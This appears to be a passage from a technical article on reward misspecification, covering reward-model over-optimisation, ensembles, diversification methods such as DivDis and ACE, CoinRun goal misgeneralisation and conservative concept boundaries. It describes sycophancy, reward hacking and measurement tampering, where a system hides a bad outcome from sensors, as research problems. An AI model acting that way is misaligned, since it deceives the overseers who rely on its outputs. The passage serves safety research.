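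The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

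This shows that the problem can reach a deployed system and get past tests that measure something else, but not that simplicity bias caused it. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Users may have sincerely preferred agreement, in which case a signal that predicted their ratings perfectly would also have rewarded agreement. OpenAI's account does not show that a less sycophantic rule fitted the same feedback equally well, which would be necessary to establish a role for simplicity.

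### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

Some newer reward models write out an explanation before they choose between two responses, so people can check the stated reasons as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person says a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is clinical. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but its explanation mentions only the bullet points.

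The researchers measured how often correct verdicts came with explanations that missed the main reason in a reference explanation. The table gives results on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with human judgements.

| Judging model | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
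| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |

The models are almost equally accurate, but the quality of their explanations varies widely. This resembles the underspecification in the cow and camel pictures, because a label that records only the winning response is consistent with many reasons for choosing it. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that rewarded a correct verdict only when the explanation was also sound reduced that share to 29.2%.

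Lai and colleagues also used the judges to train another language model. The reward rose steadily with either RRM-32B or Qwen3-14B as the judge, but on other tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Across the judges they tried, the trained model's average performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of the judge's verdicts that were both correct and well explained, and only 0.37 with the share that were correct. The comparison included only a few judges, and several were versions of the same two models.

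Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded the others against them, so an explanation that gave a different but valid reason could count as unsound. The researchers did check Gemini-3-Pro's grading against human annotators. A written explanation also does not necessarily describe how the model reached its verdict. RRM-32B may sometimes have responded to the sympathetic tone and written about bullet points afterwards, but the poor results of training with it suggest that at least some of its verdicts depended on superficial cues.

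### More optimisation, worse answers

The run with RRM-32B is an example of over-optimisation, in which further maximisation keeps raising a learned reward while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Quality typically rises at first, because the reward model scores good responses above ordinary bad ones, and falls once maximisation starts to produce responses that score well for reasons other than quality.

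The simplest way to maximise a reward model's score is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 60% of a language model's answers are correct, 39.8% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.2% are wrong but so long and elaborate that they outscore everything else. The reward model ranks every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one, so it misjudges only one answer in 500. Best-of-N therefore picks a correct answer if at least one of the N is correct and none is elaborate and wrong. A single answer is right 60% of the time. With the same reward model throughout, the best of 8 is right 98% of the time, the best of 64 is right 88% of the time, and the best of 512 only 36%.

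In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They generated up to 512 answers to each problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and chose the answer that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% as the number of answers increased, then fell to 71.5% when they chose from all 512. In one case, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers had several numbered steps but reached the wrong result.

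RLHF usually limits over-optimisation with a penalty that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. The penalty keeps the model closer to responses where the reward model is more likely to be reliable, but it also penalises changes that would be improvements.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of each answer that seems unfamiliar. This is a form of pessimism, and they estimate unfamiliarity with a second network. For any problem and answer, the reward model computes a list of numbers at one of its internal layers. The researchers froze the reward model and trained the second network to predict these numbers from the same text, using ordinary answers that the language model had given to GSM8K training problems. The second network should predict well for answers like those and badly for unusual ones.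 Its squared prediction error is the novelty penalty, and the final score is

adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before combining them, the researchers put the rewards and errors on a common scale. If λ is 1, an elaborate wrong answer with a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2 has an adjusted score of 1. It loses to a plain correct answer with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5, which has an adjusted score of 1.5.

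The method needs no new human labels. Versions in which the second network predicted the internal features more accurately gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also predicted well on unusual answers. With the penalty at its best strength, accuracy from 512 answers was 81.0%, compared with 74.9% at the same strength for a version that predicted the outputs of a random network instead.

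Yu and colleagues also tried the penalty on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, without retraining the second network. The table gives peak accuracy followed by accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
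| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, pessimism prevented most of the decline, and combining the penalty with the reward model worked best. On the other two tests, the penalty did better without the reward model. On BBH-Hard, choosing by reward eventually selected a correct answer only 1.7% of the time, so including the reward made results worse.

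The penalty alone does not measure quality. It selects the answer most like the ordinary answers in its training data, which works if ordinary answers are often right. Part of its advantage may come from format. The instructions asked for the final number after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty favours answers in this format. In their example, the top-scoring wrong answer left out the marker and fell to 996th place out of 1,000 once they included the penalty.

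The decline seen with the OpenAssistant model also appeared with two small reward models from the newer Skywork series. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model and reward models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, all much smaller than those that leading developers train. A larger reward model might make fewer errors that best-of-N could select for, but a stronger language model could also produce more convincing wrong answers.

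Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use distance as another sign that a response is unfamiliar. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a small set of features and tries to discard information that does not help to predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model had features unusually far from those of the language model's responses before RLHF. The researchers penalise this distance during training and prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism. They report consistent gains, but when Yang and colleagues used InfoRM, apparently without the distance penalty, RLHF lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 80.4% to 71.0%. An ordinary reward model raised it to 85.5%.

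Both penalties depend on exploitative responses being unusual for the reward model. But a response can also combine familiar features in a misleading way, like the cow on sand. For example, a fluent solution in the expected format with one wrong figure may differ little from ordinary answers, so a novelty penalty would barely lower its score.

### Why ensembles help only partly

Pessimistic methods can also use disagreement between reward models. Several models score each response, and the maximiser uses either the lowest score or the average, which may be reduced by a penalty for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

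Suppose that three reward models each give a short correct answer 2 points. If two of them reward length and the third doesn't, a long wrong answer might get 4, 4 and 0. Ranking answers by their lowest score would then favor the correct one. If all three reward length, the long answer might get 4, 4 and 3.5, and it would win even when ranked by its lowest score. The small spread would also make the scores seem reliable.

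Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the older one favoured long answers and several newer ones penalised them, so an ensemble containing both kinds would often disagree about length. But all five favoured a blunt wrong answer over a hedged one, and combining them would not remove that preference. They shared it even though developers had built them from several language models and trained them on different data. The members of an ordinary ensemble have more in common, and often differ only in their random seeds.

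Simplicity bias can make the members of an ensemble share errors, as it did in the ensembles of Shah and colleagues. Reward models can also share errors that come from human preferences. If the people who compared responses liked flattery or missed factual errors, every reward model trained on their comparisons can learn the same mistake, whichever rules are easiest for the networks to learn.

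## Experiments that make a network keep several rules

The members of an ordinary ensemble can share errors because nothing stops them all from learning the same simple rule. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, to prevent this. It trains one network with several output heads, which are final layers that each produce a label. Every head must label the training pictures correctly, but training also pushes the heads to disagree on new, unlabelled pictures. If every labelled cow stands on grass and the unlabelled pictures include cows on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures the heads disagree on, and the designer keeps the head that got the most right.

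### Why DivDis seeks independence

DivDis minimises the sum

Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>fit</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>) + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> L<sub>MI</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>, f<sub>j</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>reg</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>),

where f<sub>i</sub> is the i-th head and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are weights that the designer sets. L<sub>fit</sub> is a head's cross-entropy loss on the labelled pictures. L<sub>MI</sub> is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's. It is zero when the two labels are statistically independent. L<sub>reg</sub> penalises a head whose overall mix of labels on the unlabelled pictures differs from the mix the designer expects, such as the one in the training data.

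Training the heads only to disagree would be simpler, but two heads can disagree while using the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and one head labels them by background. The table compares four possible rules for the other head on those pictures.

| Other head's rule | Disagreement | Mutual information |
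|---|---|---|
| Background | 0% | 0.69 |
| Background, with the labels reversed | 100% | 0.69 |
| Animal | 50% | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 |

The reversed rule disagrees most but adds no new interpretation of the label. The mutual information penalty is as large for the reversed rule as for an exact copy, and smaller for the animal rule. The penalty is also low for a head that predicts "cow" for every input, which is why DivDis needs L<sub>reg</sub>.

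To choose between trained heads, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. Labelling random pictures also works, but wastes effort on pictures where the predictions agree.

### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues removed every picture from the Waterbirds training set in which the bird and background conflicted, so the background predicted every label. They took their unlabelled pictures from the original validation set, which contains such conflicts. DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

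On this dataset and a similarly altered CelebA, DivDis with 4 labelled pictures from the new distribution outperformed two other methods that had 128. One added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. Neither used the unlabelled pictures, which gave DivDis extra information about which features could occur separately.

On Shah and colleagues' images, which each join a digit and a vehicle, DivDis was more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for ordinary training. One label was enough to identify the better head. A person could also choose between the heads without any new label, because heat maps of a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

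DivDis did worse on the ordinary version of CelebA, which contains some conflicting pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a method called JTT reached 81.1% when researchers tuned its settings using group labels. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

### D-BAT and maximal disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a related method called D-BAT. It trains separate networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first network learns in the ordinary way. The next must fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled inputs. For two labels, 0 and 1, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

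−log(p<sub>1</sub>(0) p<sub>2</sub>(1) + p<sub>1</sub>(1) p<sub>2</sub>(0)),

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two networks' probabilities. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that labels drawn from the two networks would differ. If both networks give a cow on sand 95% for "camel", the penalty is 2.35. If the second gives 95% for "cow" instead, it is 0.10.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two binary features, such as colour and shape, that always agree in training. If the first network uses only colour and the unlabelled data include examples where the two features disagree, the best second network uses only shape. In experiments on digits whose colour always matched their label in training, an ordinarily trained network scored 12.3% when tested on randomly coloured digits, and the better D-BAT network scored 90.2%.

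On the joined digits and vehicles, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. It was 73.3% when those images came from the test distribution and 58.0% when they showed digits joined to pictures of other things, such as frogs and cats. Ordinary training scored 50.0%. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice can create another shortcut. If the networks can easily tell unlabelled images from training images, they can disagree on the unlabelled ones without learning a second feature.

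### ACE and the disagreement rate

DivDis and D-BAT each contain an assumption about how often the rules conflict in the unlabelled data. When both labels are equally common under both rules, DivDis's mutual information penalty is zero only if the rules conflict on 50% of inputs, and D-BAT's penalty is zero only if they conflict on all of them. If the animal and background rules conflict on 10% of the unlabelled pictures, two heads that follow these rules perfectly have a mutual information of 0.37, so DivDis pushes them away from the correct rules. D-BAT's penalty grows without limit as both networks become certain of the label on a picture where the rules agree.

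Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, avoid this by asking the heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs. Two of the six researchers worked at Aligned AI, a company that was seeking a patent on the method. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. While the heads keep learning from the labelled data, it repeats four steps:

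1. The designer's minimum disagreement rate determines how many inputs to look for. With a rate of 10% and a batch of 64 unlabelled pictures, ACE looks for three that head A should call "cow" and head B "camel", and three for the opposite pair of labels.
2. For every picture, ACE multiplies head A's probability of "cow" by head B's probability of "camel", then repeats the calculation with the labels exchanged.
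3. It selects the three pictures with the highest product in each direction.
4. It trains the heads to give confident, opposite answers on those six pictures and ignores the other 58.

The method amplifies small existing differences between the heads. Suppose that for an image of a cow on sand, head A gives "cow" a probability of 60% and head B gives it 45%. The product of A's probability for "cow" and B's probability against it is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. For a cow on grass, if both heads give "cow" 95%, the product is only about 0.05. ACE will therefore select the cow on sand and widen the gap, while still letting the heads agree on the cow on grass. The required rate starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads have time to develop some differences first.

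Daniels and colleagues prove that correct heads receive no penalty as long as the assumed rate is no higher than the true rate. If the designer assumes 50% and the true rate is 10%, ACE selects 32 pictures from each batch of 64, but only about six of the 64 contain a conflict. ACE then has to train the heads to disagree on at least two dozen pictures where the right rules agree. Even when the assumed rate is low enough, ACE may not find the right rules, because other pairs of rules can also reach zero penalty.

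The researchers compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, varying the true disagreement rate from 10% to 100%. They measured accuracy on both the intended and the spurious feature, using test labels to match each head to a feature.

- ACE with an assumed rate of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose.
- ACE with an assumed rate of 50% did best when the true rate was 50% or more, and poorly when it was lower.
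- DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse away from those rates.

If a designer doesn't know the true rate, Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several rates and choosing the highest that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs, but they had used the true rates and test results to set the threshold for a noticeable rise.

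They also tested the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds data, where bird type and background conflict in a few training pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with an assumed rate of 50%, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. The gap between ACE and DivDis was smaller than the variation between DivDis runs.

### One question in CoinRun

The ACE agent in the 2023 paper *CoinRun* applied this approach to rewards. It had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right and receiving no rewards, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each. ACE used these recordings and the original rewarded and unrewarded situations to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

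A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the candidates. Another agent showed a person two images, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and the person picked the one with the coin. This agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
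| Prudent, both candidates | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| One human answer | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

A single answer was therefore worth 6.3 points more than hedging between the candidates. Part of the standard agent's disadvantage could come from having no practice on the new levels, although the 100,000 steps it missed are few compared with the 200 million in its original training. The agents' behaviour is clearer evidence. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

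### The new inputs have to be available in advance

All these methods need examples of the conflict, though the examples need no labels. Stuart Armstrong, one of ACE's developers, explains why in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose each training image shows either two 0s or two 1s, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label. If the unlabelled images show a 0 above a 1, the useful features are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful features will be different. The unlabelled data therefore determine which rules the heads learn.

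The mixture of conflicting and ordinary inputs also affects accuracy. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied this mixture for DivDis and D-BAT on the joined images of digits and vehicles. Moving away from a method's best mixture lowered its accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Adjusting the weight on disagreement or adding more heads did not recover the lost accuracy.

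The designer of a robot that can switch on the lamp without moving the cup would need recordings of a lit lamp with the cup elsewhere. Practice could supply some, as it does for VICE. But a system that later searches more widely may find a conflict that none of the recordings contained, and nothing in training would have made the heads' outputs differ in that case.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried to train diverse models without separate unlabelled data. Their method encourages models to disagree on difficult training images, which it identifies by the ensemble's loss. They trained the last two layers of five copies of a network on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On slightly corrupted photographs, five ordinary models gave an average of 1.09 different labels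 per image. Their versions of DivDis and D-BAT gave 1.04, so those methods produced hardly any diversity at this scale.

The new method gave 5.00 different labels, meaning that no two models chose the same one. But the same models also gave 5.00 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the corruption did not cause most of that disagreement. Another version, tuned to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, was more selective, averaging 1.36 labels on ordinary photographs and 4.68 on photographs of plants outside the ImageNet classes.

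### The intended rule has to be among those learned

Disagreement between heads does not guarantee that any of them is right. For example, three heads might classify two unlabelled pictures of cows on sand as "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Every pair of heads disagrees on at least one picture, but no head classifies more than one correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove that in larger sets too, every pair can disagree on at least half the inputs without any head doing better than chance, even with almost twice as many heads as unlabelled inputs.

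A flexible network can represent a very large number of such rules. Even 100 unlabelled inputs can be assigned two labels in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, and many networks could match any of those labellings while fitting the training data. DivDis works in practice because the heads still favour some rules over others. Simplicity bias may therefore help by making a head that can't use the background more likely to use the animal than an arbitrary pattern of pixels. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly describe D-BAT as searching the few simplest rules for one that works on the new data.

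Those preferences depend on the network's architecture and earlier training. Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT with several architectures and pretraining methods on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on pictures of household and office objects. Switching from the best choice of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No choice was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which would do well. On Waterbirds, DivDis with the second-best choice had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Raising the number of heads from two to five left it between 48.4% and 51.7%.

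The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and trained D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images.

| Unlabelled images | Fully connected network | 18-layer image network |
|---|---|---|
| Set built to favour the fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Set built to favour the image network | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The researchers designed these sets to show an extreme case. In each set, the rule that the favoured network learned first was wrong on every unlabelled image, as D-BAT assumes. The rule that the other network learned first was right on half of the images.

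Heads can't use a feature that the network has discarded. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence of this in CoinRun agents that could ask for help. One agent, trained with the coin always at the end, asked when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its results, but less than asking at random moments did. The agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

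Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when to ask. The first took the screen as input and asked in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the original agent's internal features as input. It asked in 6.1% of time steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. Putting several heads on those frozen features would therefore be unlikely to produce one that relied on the coin. DivDis trains the shared layers along with the heads, so those layers can develop a missing feature, while Rubinstein and colleagues kept most of each network fixed.

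A later method for reward models also depends on at least one head having learned the right rule. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 heads to a reward model and kept them diverse by giving each a different fixed random function. The method averages the heads rather than choosing one, and weights each by e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is its number of mistakes on a few new comparisons. A head with two mistakes gets about 14% of the weight of a head with none. On the benchmark RewardBench, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4% before the heads were added. Averaging the new heads equally lowered this to 87.1%, apparently because the average mixed different interpretations of the data. Weighting them with ten labelled comparisons for each type of task raised the score to 89.7%.

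The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, so ten comparisons were not enough to find all the useful information in the heads. But on four datasets with other kinds of change, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras, reweighting the heads did no better than averaging them equally. The researchers suggest that none of the heads, alone or combined, matched the rule those datasets required.

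### Someone has to be able to answer

In CoinRun, a person could answer the question at a glance because the two images showed an agent at a wall and an agent at a coin. One picture from Rubinstein and colleagues' tests was harder. The models disagreed on whether it showed a "cowboy hat" or a "comic book". The official label was "cowboy hat", but the picture was drawn in the style of a comic, so both labels were reasonable. A person would need to know what the designers wanted the classifier for to choose between them.

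Trinh and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a second agent as the helper. It had already learned the right goal by training on levels with the coin in random places. They did not penalize the first agent's reward for using the helper's time, and instead compared results at equal rates of asking for help. A designer with such a helper could often use it to train the first agent directly.

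The hardest cases are when a person can't tell a real success from a false one. If a robot puts a convincing photograph of the cup in front of the camera, asking the person about the camera image won't reveal which head is right. The person would have to inspect the shelf, and some tasks may not allow such an inspection.

### Choosing, averaging or requiring agreement

Once the heads have learned different rules, a designer can keep one of them, use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, or have the system act only where they all agree. Suppose one head of a goal classifier checks whether the cup is on the shelf and another checks whether a lamp is lit. The table gives the probability of success according to each head, and the average and minimum of the two probabilities.

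| State | Cup head | Lamp head | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf, lamp on | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Cup elsewhere, lamp on | 2% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Cup on shelf, lamp off | 98% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Cup elsewhere, lamp off | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Keeping the cup head gives the right answer in all four states, but it does not make the classifier conservative. The cup head is 98% confident about a cup in the dark, and it is correct only because a person supplied the missing information. If a later state shows a photograph of the cup, the earlier choice between cup and lamp does not lower the classifier's confidence.

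Averaging the heads gives 50% where they conflict, which matches the evidence in the original examples. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this averaging on photographs by training four D-BAT networks on five classes of CIFAR-10, with the other five classes as unlabelled data. On pictures from CIFAR-100, most averaged confidences were below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble gave many above 0.9. Accuracy on familiar classes fell only from 92% to 91.2%.

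Averaging two heads' predictions can give the same result whether they confidently contradict each other or are both unsure. Rubinstein and colleagues instead take the highest probability that any model gives to each label, then average these over the labels. With two labels, two heads that give 95% to opposite labels score 0.95, while two that give 50% to each label score 0.5. This measure detected unfamiliar images better than many existing methods.

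Such a warning is useful if the system then stops or asks a person. If a robot instead maximises the average, it still earns 50% for switching on the lamp without moving the cup. The prudent CoinRun agent had a similar incentive, because it could earn half the maximum by satisfying only one of its two candidate rewards.

A goal classifier becomes conservative when it accepts a state only if all its heads do. With the minimum of the heads' scores as its score, the classifier gives the lamp alone 2%, so the robot gains almost nothing until it also moves the cup. For two heads, the minimum equals the average minus half the gap between the scores, so taking the minimum is a form of pessimism. The classifier also rejects a cup on the shelf in the dark, which is a real success. Each further head can only shrink the set of states the classifier accepts. If the heads disagree about everything, as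 the most diverse models of Rubinstein and colleagues did, it accepts nothing.

Daniels and colleagues tested agreement on measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes a bad outcome look good to the sensors, such as by hiding the fact that a diamond is missing from a vault. The training labels came from trusted cases with accurate measurements, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" always matched. In the untrusted cases, about 10% of the apparent successes were fake. The system never tampered when the outcome was good, so the researchers trained the heads to disagree in only one direction and classified the outcome as bad wherever they disagreed.

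ACE came within one percentage point of the best method's AUC on the vault task. On a second task, which used generated stories, it clearly beat the simpler methods but not the best one. The best method looked for measurements that contradicted one another. ACE didn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might still work against a system that tampers with every sensor consistently. The models were small, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

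Tampering detection suits this approach unusually well because a good outcome always came with good measurements, so requiring both rejected no real successes. The cup and the lamp are not related in this way, so requiring both could reject real successes. In either case, agreement protects only against errors that the heads do not share. A photograph of the cup beside a lit lamp could satisfy both heads, and a system that maximises the lower of their two scores would gain as much from producing that state as from moving the cup.

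## Whether a concept boundary can be both simple and narrow

If a goal classifier had a head for every rule that fits the examples and accepted a state only when every head accepted it, it would accept nothing but the examples, and a robot could never recognise a new success. A conservative boundary avoids this because its rule must also be simple.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a reference website about AI safety, introduces the idea with a guessing game. One player has a concept in mind, and the other asks whether particular numbers belong to it. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. The table lists four rules that fit these answers and how many numbers from 1 to 100 each rule accepts. The rule lengths are illustrative, since a rule's length depends on the language used to write it.

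| Rule | Length | Numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 3 bits | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 8 bits | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 10 bits | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 20 bits | 4 |

At first, a concept can be made much narrower with little added complexity. Narrowing "all odd numbers" to "odd numbers from 3 to 19" takes five more bits and removes 41 numbers. Narrowing the primes to the exact list takes ten more bits and removes only 7, 11 and 17. Arbital calls the exact list conservative but not simple.

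### Smiling faces and burritos

According to Arbital, a very early proposal for making AI safe was to train it on smiling faces as examples of what to bring about. Even if the AI learned about real faces and not just pictures, the simplest concept might also admit molecule-sized smiley faces. An AI that maximized the number of smiles would then make those, because a given amount of matter yields far more of them than of people. A conservative concept might admit only smiles on the faces of people feeling pleasure. Arbital doesn't call this a solution, and gives the example that an AI that also kept to familiar causes of smiles might give people heroin.

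In the burrito problem, an AI sees five burritos and five other objects and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. If the designers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the rule may still allow ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. They would have to think of every danger in advance. A conservative rule relies instead on the five good burritos, none of which were poisonous, but it must still allow new burritos that differ from those five.

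Arbital applies the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, before it considered building one with nanomachines.

### How examples can favour the smaller concept

Suppose each rule starts with a probability proportional to 2<sup>−length</sup>, roughly the pattern that Mingard and colleagues found in networks with random weights. If examples only eliminate the rules they contradict, the four that fit keep their relative probabilities, and "all odd numbers" has a probability of 96%. A learner that averages over the rules accepts 51 with 96% confidence, although it has no positive example above 19.

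The size principle, which comes from psychological research on how people generalise, also takes account of how many things a rule accepts. It treats each positive example as a random draw from the concept. If a rule accepts |h| numbers, each of them has a probability of 1/|h|, so after n positive examples

P(rule) ∝ 2<sup>−length</sup> × (1/|h|)<sup>n</sup>.

Four random draws with replacement from the odd numbers below 100 have a 1 in 6.25 million chance of producing 3, 5, 13 and 19 in that order, compared with 1 in 2,401 if the draws are from the primes from 3 to 19.

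| Rule | Probability if fit alone counts | Probability under the size principle |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 96% | 2% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 3% | 58% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 0.8% | 40% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

The learner now gives 51 a 2% probability of belonging to the concept. The probability for 7 is still above 99%, because only the exact list excludes it, and the probability for 9 is 60%.

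The probability of "all odd numbers" falls with each positive example, from 96% to 81%, 42%, 11% and 2%. Under the size principle, more examples of the same kind shift the balance from a broad rule towards a narrow one, whereas in the earlier accounts of simplicity bias, more cows on grass never changed the balance between the animal rule and the background rule. The prior still delays memorisation. If further draws only repeated the same four numbers, the exact list would not become the most probable rule until the thirteenth draw.

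The same calculation gives 23 a probability of 2%, which is too low if the player was thinking of primes in general. Adding "all primes" as a fifth rule with a length of 6 bits raises the figure only to 6%, so the learner is still 94% confident that 23 does not belong. If the examples were not random draws, that confidence is as unjustified as the earlier 96% for 51.

### When examples count as random draws

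In Arbital's game, the guesser chooses which numbers to ask about. The positive answers are all below 20 because the guesser never asked about a larger odd number, so the lack of larger positives is not evidence about the concept. The size principle therefore doesn't apply, and on these priors the probability that 51 fits the concept stays at 96%. Refusing 51 is still the better choice only if wrongly accepting it would do more than about 26 times as much harm as rightly accepting it would do good.

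Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, call the random-draw assumption strong sampling. Under weak sampling, an example only rules out the concepts it contradicts. Strong sampling is correct if every member of the concept is equally likely to appear and the examples are independent, but they argue that few real situations are that simple. They imagine someone learning how strong beer is from two glasses of Victoria Bitter, one of Tooheys New and one of Coopers Pale Ale, all between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. These would be strong evidence that all beer lies between 4% and 5% if they were four random draws, but two of the glasses are the same beer, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same places. A careful drinker would therefore not be astonished by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

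Their model mixes the two assumptions. With probability θ an example is a random draw from the concept, and otherwise it could have been any of the possible items, which number |X| in total. The probability of an example that fits the rule is then

(1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|.

Applied to the number game, where |X| is 100, the formula gives these results.

| θ | Probability that 51 belongs |
|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 96% |
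| 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 2% |

The answer is very sensitive to θ when θ is small, and it may not be possible to infer θ from the examples alone. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people generalised as if they assumed some mixture, but the mixture varied widely between people.

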